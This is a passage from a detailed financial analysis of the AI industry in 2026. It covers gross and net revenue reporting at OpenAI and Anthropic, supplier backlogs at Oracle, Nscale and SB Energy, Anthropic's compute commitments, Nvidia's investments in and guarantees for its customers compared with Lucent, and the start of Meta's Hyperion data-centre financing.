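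The size of the reaction suggests that many investors had not realized the $70 billion was a gross figure, since the report contained little bad news for anyone who already knew. Investors who had taken the $70 billion as OpenAI's own money had a reason to sell shares in Oracle, but not in chipmakers. Oracle needs OpenAI to pay its bills under very large contracts, and OpenAI can pay only from what it keeps or raises. Demand for chips depends on how much people use OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft, and the gross figure is the better guide to that.

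### Comparing the two companies

Axios gives the difference between net and gross revenue for Anthropic, and the October reports give it for OpenAI, so the two companies can be roughly compared on both bases. 鲍 reported that OpenAI's new documents showed a run rate of about $30 billion for July, where earlier reports had given about $40 billion. The table assumes that the same difference in method explains that gap. Anthropic's net figures are its gross figures less the 6 to 10 percent reduction.

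| Annualized revenue, $ billion | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | 65 | 59 to 61 |
| OpenAI, end of July 2026 | About 40 | About 30 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | 68 | 61 to 64 |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | 68 to 70 | Nearly 50 |

By the end of September, OpenAI had roughly caught up with Anthropic on the gross figures, but Anthropic was still ahead by more than $10 billion on the net figures. The last two rows cover slightly different periods, because Anthropic's figure is an average for the quarter and OpenAI's is for the end of the quarter, but this difference is too small to close the net gap.

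The July rows also change an earlier comparison by Axios, which set Anthropic's gross $65 billion against OpenAI's $40 billion and estimated that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead if it reported net revenue. If OpenAI's $40 billion already included partners' sales, Anthropic's lead on net figures was nearer $30 billion.

The choice of method affects OpenAI's revenue figure much more than Anthropic's, because partners' shares make up 26 to 29 percent of OpenAI's gross figure and 6 to 10 percent of Anthropic's. To convert either company's revenue precisely, a reader would need to know what customers paid through partners, how much the partners kept, and where in the accounts the company recorded that amount. For a run rate, the reader would also need to know what period the company multiplied and what share of sales customers have contracted to buy.

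Some of this may soon be public for Anthropic. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before releasing its staff's correspondence with the company, so Anthropic's could be released as early as mid-December 2026. Those letters should show whether the staff questioned the gross treatment and, if so, how Anthropic defended it. Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, must include a section in which the auditor describes any especially difficult judgments in the audit, which could include revenue.

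OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026, and investors generally expect it to list in 2027, according to 鲍. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that it was not a wise time to go public. A public S-1 would have to explain how OpenAI recognizes revenue. But GAAP does not require a company that reports revenue net to publish what its partners' customers paid, so investors may still have to estimate OpenAI's gross revenue after it lists.

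## Oracle, Nscale and Anthropic: contracts far larger than current revenue

A company records revenue for what it has already delivered. The largest sums in AI companies' filings are for computing that suppliers have not yet delivered, often from data centres they have not finished building. Oracle, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI and others, holds contracts worth almost ten times its yearly revenue. Nscale, a young British company that rents out AI chips, has contracts worth more than 3,000 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic, which buys computing, has committed about $900 billion to its suppliers, while its own customers had contracted for only $10.8 billion of future service at the end of June.

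### One contract in two sets of accounts

Suppose a model developer agrees at the end of 2026 to pay a cloud provider $2 billion a year for five years, starting in January 2028. The contract is take-or-pay, so the developer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. On the day they sign, the provider has delivered nothing and the developer owes nothing yet, so neither company records the contract on its balance sheet, and they disclose it elsewhere.

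| | At signing | After a year of service | Do auditors check the year-end figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's revenue so far | 0 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Provider's remaining performance obligations | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| Provider's "backlog" or "total contract value" | $10 billion or more | $8 billion or more | No |
| Developer's expense so far | 0 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Developer's purchase obligation | $10 billion | $8 billion | Only if it is in the notes to the accounts |

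Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are the GAAP measure of contracted revenue for goods and services not yet delivered. If a customer could leave on 90 days' notice without a penalty, the provider would count only the payments the customer could not avoid. The provider can also exclude contracts of a year or less and many usage-based fees from RPO. Backlog and total contract value have no standard definition. A company can include optional extensions, or contracts that still depend on financing, in these figures as long as it does not mislead investors about what they mean.

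As with network capacity, a contract for particular machines counts as a lease rather than a service. The provider reports future lease payments instead of RPO, and the developer discloses a lease that has not yet begun. When the lease begins, the developer adds the present value of the payments, about $8.0 billion at 8 percent interest, to its balance sheet. Developers that owe the same payments can therefore report very different amounts of debt, depending on whether their contracts are leases or services.

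If the developer later finds that it does not need the capacity, under GAAP it generally records no loss on a service contract until it ends the contract or permanently stops using the capacity. Until then it records the cost year by year, so an investor worried about excess commitments has to look for them in the disclosures rather than on the balance sheet.

Auditors check the notes to the annual accounts but normally give quarterly figures only a lighter review. None of the contract totals below has had a full audit, because each dates from between year-ends or uses the company's own definition. The revenues beside them come from annual accounts.

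### Three sellers

| Seller | Measure | Amount | Last full year's revenue | Amount divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | RPO, 31 August 2026 | $664 billion | $67.4 billion | 9.9 |
| Nscale | Total contract value, 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $33.0 million | About 3,130 |
| SB Energy | Backlog, September 2026 filing | $439 billion | $213.5 million | About 2,060 |

Cape Fear Advisors compiled these figures from the companies' filings. Of the three totals, only Oracle's follows a GAAP definition. Oracle is also already delivering on a large scale. Oracle (2026) reported that its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in the quarter to the end of August. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's article about Oracle's earnings call on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that Oracle handed over 850 megawatts of AI computing in that quarter, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.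 Customers were using 97.9 percent of its AI chips.

Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, said on the call that about half of the RPO should become revenue within 36 months. That is $332 billion, or an average of $111 billion a year, compared with the total revenue of at least $90 billion that Oracle expects this fiscal year. The other half would come after August 2029. Oracle also signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter. It said they would require none of its own capital, because customers pay in advance or supply their own hardware, but they will produce no revenue until fiscal 2028 or later.

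Full data centres are good evidence that Oracle can turn contracts into revenue as long as its customers can pay. They are much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI will be able to pay in 2030. GAAP does not require Oracle to disclose how much of the $664 billion depends on OpenAI.

Nscale's contracts are also take-or-pay, but only $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion total was active at the end of August. Two customers account for about 85 percent of the total. Anthropic agreed in August to pay up to $44.6 billion, and Microsoft agreed to pay up to $43.8 billion through 2033.

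Nscale defines total contract value itself, so the figure needs checking against GAAP. At the end of June, Nscale had RPO of $56.4 billion and another $2.0 billion of minimum lease payments. Those figures predate the Anthropic contracts, and adding the contracts' maximum value of $44.6 billion brings the total to $103.0 billion. Nearly all of the gap between total contract value and the GAAP figures therefore seems to come from the different dates rather than a looser definition. The main uncertainty is whether Nscale can build the capacity.

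SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building data centres for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. It expects about $1 billion, or 0.2 percent, of its $439 billion backlog to become revenue within 24 months. The company warns in its registration statement that the backlog is "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions", but someone who sees only the $439 billion in a headline will miss that. Investors seem to have discounted the backlog. The financial news service IFR reported in September that SB Energy had postponed its share sale because investors valued the company below the $50 billion it wanted.

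Investors who add the sellers' contract totals together may count the same computing twice. Microsoft rents capacity from Nscale and sells capacity to Anthropic, so any Nscale capacity it resells appears in both Nscale's and Microsoft's totals. Neither company would be doing anything wrong, just as a chip maker and a cloud provider can both count the same customer's dollar as revenue.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

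Anthropic's latest total for purchase commitments and leases is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The yearly averages in the table are calculated from the totals it gives.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
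| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic can pay the first year's bills. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. That is about twice what falls due in the year, and Anthropic has since raised more by selling shares.

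The payments from late 2027 to 2030 will be harder to cover. In the third quarter of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue. At that share, paying $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly three times the third quarter's annualized $68 billion. Anthropic has grown much faster than that in the past, but it told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

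Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

This rule is cautious if the forecasts are good, though it still implies about a one in ten chance that revenue falls short of the plan. The forecasts have also changed. Around the time Amodei spoke, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its commitments through 2030 now total $451.6 billion.

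### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left its total blank in the October S-1, so journalists and analysts added up the contracts it described. The company gave its own figure in November.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| "At least" $475 billion | Cloud contracts in the October S-1, including SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
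| Up to $517 billion | A September count by the news site The Information of deals announced over 11 months |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion plus leases of AI chips |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of 2 November, including contracts signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | The same total as of 10 November |

Kahn reported both the $475 billion and the $750 billion figures. The words "at least" are misleading for the smaller figure because it includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which Anthropic can avoid by cancelling. OpenAI's figure of about $750 billion is a forecast of its spending on computing through 2030, not a sum of its contracts.

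The $900.9 billion total may be incomplete. Zinner points out that Anthropic has agreed to buy more computing on Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of commitments because the price and quantity are not settled. If the overall total also excludes it, Anthropic's plans exceed $1 trillion.

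The table of commitments has a more serious gap. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and $29.2 billion for 2027, so a reader would conclude that at most $34.4 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's full figure for that year was $69.8 billion at the time. The table's total is lower because it excludes items such as leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September. Anthropic did not hide the difference, since it also disclosed the full figure, but readers have to combine several passages to see it now that the SEC no longer requires a single table of contractual obligations.

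### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | After a similar breach by Microsoft, or for any part of the capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
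| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its contracts with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Few cloud contracts are firmer, but the provider still has to deliver the capacity before it can record the revenue.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs AI data centres, is much easier to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the original terms as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. They later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. If Anthropic left both agreements as early as it could, by early April and the end of May 2027,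 it would owe roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December onwards, a small fraction of the $120.5 billion.

Other contracts depend on the supplier. Nscale has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, another company that rents out AI chips, lapses if Lambda cannot lease a building. Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion was subject to conditions like these or to termination rights. Only $4.3 billion of that fell due in the year to September 2027. The SpaceX contract alone would cost Anthropic $12.4 billion from June to September 2027, all of which it could avoid, so the $213.8 billion apparently leaves out at least part of that contract. Subtracting the $213.8 billion from the total leaves $681.6 billion, which is best treated as an upper limit on Anthropic's firm commitments.

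### Customers who can leave Anthropic

Anthropic commits to its suppliers for much longer than its customers commit to it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use and can often leave at short notice. Its remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized) were $10.8 billion at the end of June, less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

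Comparing $10.8 billion with $900.9 billion overstates the mismatch, because Anthropic's RPO leaves out most of what its customers will probably buy. According to EconoTimes, it includes only money customers have paid in advance and amounts they cannot cancel. Sales can continue without such commitments, as they do for an electricity company whose customers are free to use less next month.

Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, so Anthropic does not appear to depend on a handful of buyers the way Nscale does.

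But retention during a boom is weak evidence that customers would stay through a downturn or a price war. A business can switch to a rival's model far more easily than a household can switch its electricity grid. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which should make its revenue more secure but reduce what it earns from each sale. If remaining performance obligations (RPO) grew faster than revenue, that would suggest the mismatch was shrinking.

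### What one-year tests miss

If a customer provides 10 percent or more of a company's revenue for the year, GAAP requires the company to disclose the amount, but not the customer's name. Suppose the provider in the earlier example also earns $100 million a year from many small customers.

| $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from small customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue from the developer | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
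| Developer's share of revenue | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| RPO at year end | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The developer first passes the 10 percent test in the accounts for 2028, which the provider publishes in early 2029, more than two years after signing. RPO includes the $10 billion from the start, but the provider reports it as a single total, so an investor cannot tell how many customers it comes from. A separate GAAP rule, on concentrated risks, covers only risks that could cause severe harm within about a year.

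Anthropic signed its contracts with Nscale in August 2026. They contributed nothing to Nscale's 2025 revenue but make up 43 percent of its total contract value. Investors know this because Nscale chose to describe the contracts, or its lawyers judged them material. SEC rules require companies to discuss known trends and any material dependence on particular customers, but they rely on managers' judgment and set no numerical threshold.

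A company does not have to file ordinary commercial contracts publicly unless its business is "substantially dependent" on them, and SpaceX's filings show how much room that test leaves for judgment. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, when SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered filing its Anthropic contracts. SpaceX replied that it was not dependent on them, because it could easily find other users for the capacity and either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

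In the third quarter, an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or $5.03 billion, up from 19.5 percent in the second. Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B was Anthropic. This is consistent with the $5.0 billion Anthropic said it spent on short-term computing that quarter, though neither company has confirmed the link. The 10 percent test did reveal a dominant customer here. But SpaceX's argument is weaker than it was in June. With a short notice period, SpaceX could lose a third of its revenue within months, and whether it could easily replace the customer depends on demand at the time.

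Sometimes the buyer's filing includes information missing from the seller's. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's S-1 shows minimum payments to Amazon equal to about 19 percent of that. But Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave had announced a multi-year contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release without mentioning it in any SEC filing. Nothing public suggests that CoreWeave was required to disclose the contract in a filing.

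### Why contracts come before capacity

Contracts worth thousands of times a company's revenue are not suspicious in themselves. A gas pipeline builder often signs 20-year contracts with customers first, because lenders want evidence of demand before they pay for construction. The day before the pipeline opens, its owner may have billions of dollars of contracts and no revenue. Cape Fear Advisors make the same point about AI data centres, where a contracted project has a high ratio of contract value to revenue until the builder delivers it. CoreWeave already operates large data centres, and its contract with the trading firm Jane Street is worth only 1.2 times CoreWeave's yearly revenue. Nscale's ratio will fall as its data centres open, even if it signs no new customers.

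The contracts also make today's builders safer than many of the 1990s carriers, which laid fibre based on traffic forecasts and then looked for customers. A take-or-pay contract moves the risk of weak demand from the builder to the buyer, and a few buyers now carry much of that risk. Anthropic has large contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Nscale, and a 20-year lease with the data centre owner TeraWulf worth 113 times TeraWulf's yearly revenue. If Anthropic could not pay, all six suppliers would suffer at once, much as Lucent did when its young carrier customers failed together.

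The builders also need to borrow. Anthropic added a warning to its November filing that suppliers might deliver late, or not at all, if financing became scarce. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies with no substantial revenue beyond AI data centres. Those companies compete with SpaceX, so he has an interest in saying this, but SB Energy's postponed share sale suggests that investors had become more selective.

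Anthropic's position resembles WorldCom's when WorldCom leased lines ahead of demand. Those leases were lawful, and WorldCom committed fraud only when it hid their cost. Anthropic has published its minimum payments and records the computing it buys as an expense. That expense contributed to the third-quarter loss it reported 16 days before pricing its shares.

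## Nvidia and its customers: suppliers that invest in their buyers

AI developers have promised to pay for far more computing than their current revenue would cover, and some of their suppliers are helping them pay. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, buys shares in its customers, guarantees part of their rent and promises to buy computing capacity that they cannot sell. It spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' stock between late January and 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*).

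Nvidia's rival AMD has instead given OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for a cent each. Both methods help a customer pay for chips, but AMD has to subtract the value of that right from its revenue, while Nvidia normally subtracts nothing when it buys a customer's shares at a fair price.

### What Nvidia has paid and promised

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia as part of a $110 billion funding round. Nvidia's accounts give only a total for all its shareholdings, so they don't show how much of the $30 billion Nvidia has paid or what its stake in the cloud company CoreWeave is worth.

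The July amounts below come from the quarterly report of Nvidia (2026), and the October amounts from Osmonbekov.

| Form of support | Amount | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that Nvidia holds | $99 billion | 26 July |
| Further share purchases it has promised | $25 billion | 26 July |
| Cloud capacity it will buy if nobody else does | $32 billion | 25 October |
| Data centre leases it expects to pass to other companies | $20 billion | 26 July |
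| Guarantees of other companies' payments, at most | $118 billion | 25 October |

The shareholdings were worth about $40 billion in January. Some of the increase came from higher share prices rather than new investment, and not all of the companies are customers. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that some of the company's suppliers might also need "assistance in terms of capital".

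One deal accounts for $105 billion of the guarantees. SB Energy is building a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years, and Nvidia has agreed to cover defined parts of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaults. The guarantee grows as SB Energy finishes each of nine phases, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's other guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October.

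Under some of its deals, a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia agrees, typically for six years, to rent whatever capacity the company cannot sell to others. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take it, and Nvidia's commitment falls. Nvidia signed an early agreement of this kind, initially worth $6.3 billion, with CoreWeave in September 2025. Between May and July 2026, it introduced a broader version that can also give it a share of the cloud companies' revenue.

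Nvidia may soon rely more on outside money. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The investors would provide the money and judge the risks themselves, though Nvidia might cover part of the loss on some projects if the equipment ended up worth less than expected.

Other suppliers make similar arrangements. Cape Fear Advisors describe an entity that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release but called it only "a customer" in its SEC filing. Amazon agreed to lend Anthropic money in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, which is close to traditional vendor financing.

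### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

Under GAAP, money that a seller gives its customer counts as a discount unless the seller gets something separate in return. If the seller pays more than that thing is worth, it subtracts the excess from revenue. If it cannot reasonably estimate the value, it subtracts the whole payment.

Suppose a chip maker sells a developer $100 million of chips that cost $25 million to make, a margin close to Nvidia's. The chip maker also supports the developer in one of three ways: it buys the developer's shares for what they are worth, overpays for them, or gives the developer warrants for the chip maker's own shares.

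| Chip maker's accounts, $ million | Pays 40 for shares worth 40 | Pays 40 for shares worth 30 | Gives warrants worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Cost of the chips | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Gross profit | 75 | 65 | 35 |
| Shares recorded as an asset | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Net cash received | 35 | 35 | 75 |

In the first two columns, the chip maker reports the highest revenue but receives the least cash. Its accounts in the first column would be the same even if the developer could not have bought any chips without the $40 million. An accountant has to compare the price of the shares with their value, but does not have to work out what the customer would have done without the money. The rule therefore usually does not apply to shares bought at fair value, as long as the customer needs the chips and the two deals have no hidden terms.

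For a private company, the best evidence of fair value is the price that independent investors pay in the same funding round. That evidence is weaker when suppliers provide much of the money. Nvidia and Amazon, which also sells computing to OpenAI, accounted for $80 billion of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in February.

The rule also covers payments to companies that buy the seller's products from its direct customers. OpenAI mostly rents computers containing Nvidia's chips from cloud companies, so Nvidia and its auditor have to judge whether OpenAI counts as such a buyer. If Nvidia pays a fair price for OpenAI's shares, the question matters little, because there is nothing to subtract from revenue.

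AMD's deal with OpenAI resembles the arrangement in the third column. In October 2025, AMD granted OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. AMD measures the warrant's value at the grant date and subtracts it from revenue as it sells the chips. If AMD's shares later triple, the amount subtracted stays the same, although the warrant costs AMD's other shareholders much more.

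Cloud companies have paid customers in shares too. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares before CoreWeave went public. If OpenAI paid nothing for them, CoreWeave should subtract their value from the revenue it earns from OpenAI.

Nvidia's promises to buy capacity are harder to judge, and they are the closest of its arrangements to the reciprocal deals of 2001. Nvidia needs a lot of computing for its own research, so it may have a good use for the capacity. If it pays the market price for computing that it uses, it has nothing to subtract from its revenue. But the cloud companies will have the most unsold capacity when demand is weak, which is also when the market price will probably be lowest. Nvidia warns investors that it may not be able to use or resell everything it has agreed to buy.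 If it paid more than the market price for computers that then stood idle, the payment would be hard to distinguish from a partial refund on its chips.

### Gains for the investor and losses for the developer

A company that holds shares in a listed business normally revalues them at the market price every quarter and includes the change in its profit. Private shares have no market price, so Nvidia records them at cost. It adjusts the value when it sees a new price in an orderly deal for the same or similar shares, such as a funding round, or when the shares are impaired.

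Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that could convert into shares. In the first quarter of 2026 it reported a $12.3 billion gain on private shareholdings, mainly Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The gain was larger than Amazon's total investment in Anthropic, but Amazon received no cash from it.

Cape Fear Advisors write that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge". Suppose a cloud company pays $5 billion for a developer's convertible notes, and a later funding round raises their value to $15 billion. The cloud company has gained $10 billion. If the developer carries the notes at fair value, its liability rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, and it reports a loss of $10 billion. When the notes convert into ordinary shares, the liability becomes equity, and later rises in the share price no longer reduce the developer's profit.

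The statement is too broad, because it applies only to financing that the developer records as a liability at fair value. A developer reports no loss when its ordinary shares rise in value, but an investor that holds them can report a gain. The developer and the investor may also revalue the financing at different times.

These gains make Nvidia's net income a poor measure of its chip business. The figures below for the first two quarters come from Nvidia's July report. For the October quarter, the income figure is the one Nvidia published on 17 November, and the gain on shares comes from Osmonbekov.

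| $ billion, quarter ending in 2026 | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 53.5 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| Net gains on shares | 15.9 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |

Operating income rose 45 percent between the April and October quarters, but net income rose only 12 percent because the gains on shares had nearly disappeared. An investor who followed only net income would have overestimated the business in the April quarter and underestimated its growth afterwards.

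When a customer pays for chips with money that Nvidia invested, Nvidia counts the payment as cash from operations and its own investment as an investing outflow. The same split made Global Crossing's operating cash flow look stronger. The usual check, subtracting capital spending from operating cash flow, does not correct for this because buying shares is not capital spending. In the half-year to July, Nvidia's operations produced $74.4 billion in cash, and it spent $42.4 billion on shares.

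### The argument about who pays for demand

Critics say Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales. Smith quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who worried in 2025 that some AI revenue was just the same money going in circles. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. Kisner also thinks Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies.

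Nvidia answered such criticism in a memo to stock analysts in November 2025. It said it did not rely on vendor financing, its investments were small compared with its revenue, and the companies it invested in raised most of their money elsewhere. The claim about size was correct at the time but is now out of date. Nvidia had spent $4.95 billion on shares in the first nine months of its fiscal year, about 3 percent of its revenue for the period, based on its annual results (Nvidia, 2026). In the same months of the following year, that share was 20 percent.

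Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a strategic reason for investing that month. He wanted every leading AI model to run on Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). This explains why Nvidia invests, but not how many chips the developers would buy without its money.

Nvidia says in its July report that AI developers and smaller cloud companies have strong demand for computing but cannot get long-term contracts and financing on the same terms as companies with high credit ratings. Nvidia and its critics therefore seem to agree that some purchases would be smaller or later without its support. They disagree about whether the buyers will eventually earn enough to pay for their purchases themselves, which was also the main question about Lucent's loans.

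Smith separates two fears that critics often combine. The first is that circular deals inflate revenue and mislead investors, and the second is that they make many companies financially dependent on one another. On the first fear, Smith distinguishes vendor financing from secret round trips. Nvidia publishes the totals of its support and the main terms of its largest guarantee, and there is no public evidence of side agreements like AOL's. The second fear applies even if every deal is lawful and fully disclosed.

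If all $58.1 billion from Nvidia's recent share purchases had immediately come back as chip orders, it would have supplied 20 percent of the company's $293.6 billion revenue in those nine months. That is a rough upper limit on the revenue the purchases could have funded directly. The true figure must be lower, because some of the money went to companies that are not customers, and developers also spend on staff, electricity and other suppliers.

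Guarantees could have a larger effect for less money. A landlord or bank that would refuse OpenAI on its own may accept it if Nvidia guarantees the payments, and Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. The 20 percent figure does not include these guarantees.

Connor and colleagues expect regulators and courts to ask whether companies' reported growth comes from independent demand. Nvidia could help investors answer this by publishing how much of its revenue comes, directly or through cloud companies, from businesses it has funded or guaranteed. It does not report that figure, and says only that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by renting computing from Nvidia's customers. That company is probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

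### How Nvidia compares with Lucent

Lucent's revenue in fiscal 2000, excluding its chip business, was about $29 billion. Nvidia's was about $362 billion in the four quarters to October 2026.

| Measure | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, guarantees and similar promises | $8.1 billion | $150 billion |
| The same as a share of a year's revenue | 28% | 41% |
| Money provided, as a share of revenue | 7% | Up to 20% |
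| Average time to collect payment | 114 days | About 60 days |
| Cash from operations | −$0.7 billion in the year | $74.4 billion in six months |

Nvidia's $150 billion consists of guarantees and promises to buy spare cloud capacity. Nvidia has promised more relative to its revenue than Lucent did, but most of its promises extend over many years and the largest has not yet taken effect. The two figures in the "money provided" row measure different things. Lucent's is the $2.0 billion that customers had drawn by the end of the year, and Nvidia's is nine months of share purchases, including shares in companies that are not customers. Lucent's customers also had to repay the money, whereas Nvidia has no right to repayment as a shareholder.

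Nvidia collects its bills much faster than Lucent did. In late July customers owed it $63.1 billion, and five of them owed 70 percent of that. The total equaled 60 days of that quarter's sales, up from about 51 days in January, because Nvidia gave some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. Lucent's collection time also rose, but partly because newer carriers were struggling.

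But fast payment is weak evidence against circular funding. A developer that has just sold shares to Nvidia can pay for its chips on time, as AOL's partners paid for their advertising. Lucent lent to its customers, so their difficulties showed up as unpaid bills. If Nvidia's customers get into trouble, the first signs are more likely to be a fall in the value of the shares Nvidia holds in them and calls on its guarantees.

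The buyers' other income is a better test, and Nvidia is in a stronger position on it than Lucent was. About half of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter came from "hyperscale" customers, mainly the largest cloud and internet companies, most of which can pay for chips with income from their established businesses. Lucent depended more on young carriers that had few customers of their own. If OpenAI stopped paying its cloud bills, its cloud providers would lose money first, and Nvidia would lose orders later.

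OpenAI's revenue covered only 38 percent of its costs in 2025, so it relied on investors for much of the rest, while Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 9 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its own investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, and the rest from other customers. Both developers earn far more from outside customers than a business would if it existed only to recycle a supplier's money.

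There is less evidence on how fully customers use the equipment. Winstar left some of Lucent's goods in boxes. Oracle's customers were using nearly all of Oracle's AI chips, but Oracle is only one buyer, and developers can use chips while losing money. Nvidia's inventory of finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion between January and July while its quarterly sales rose by 41 percent, so it was not accumulating unsold chips. That inventory figure would not include chips that customers have bought but cannot yet install.

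When a carrier defaulted, Lucent lost only what the equipment had cost to make. Nvidia would have to pay any claim on its Ohio guarantee in full, because the guarantee covers rent and electricity rather than products it sells at a profit. At its present earnings Nvidia could afford the full $105 billion, which is less than its operating income for the two quarters to October. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips.

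## Meta's Hyperion data centre and the working life of AI chips

Nvidia's guarantees help other companies borrow for AI developers. Meta has also given a guarantee, to the joint venture building Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The venture does the borrowing, so its debt is not on Meta's balance sheet. The $27 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling. Meta will supply the chips separately, and its profit will depend partly on how many years it expects them to last.

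### How Meta financed Hyperion

The arrangement, which Meta announced in October 2025, has four main parts:

1. Meta transferred land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture called Beignet. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of it and Meta owns 20 percent. Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash and Meta took out $3 billion, according to Verdict's *Meta, Blue Owl Capital create JV for Hyperion data centre campus*.
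2. Beignet sold bonds to outside investors, including the fund manager PIMCO. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, as Fortune (2025) reported. They mature after about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).
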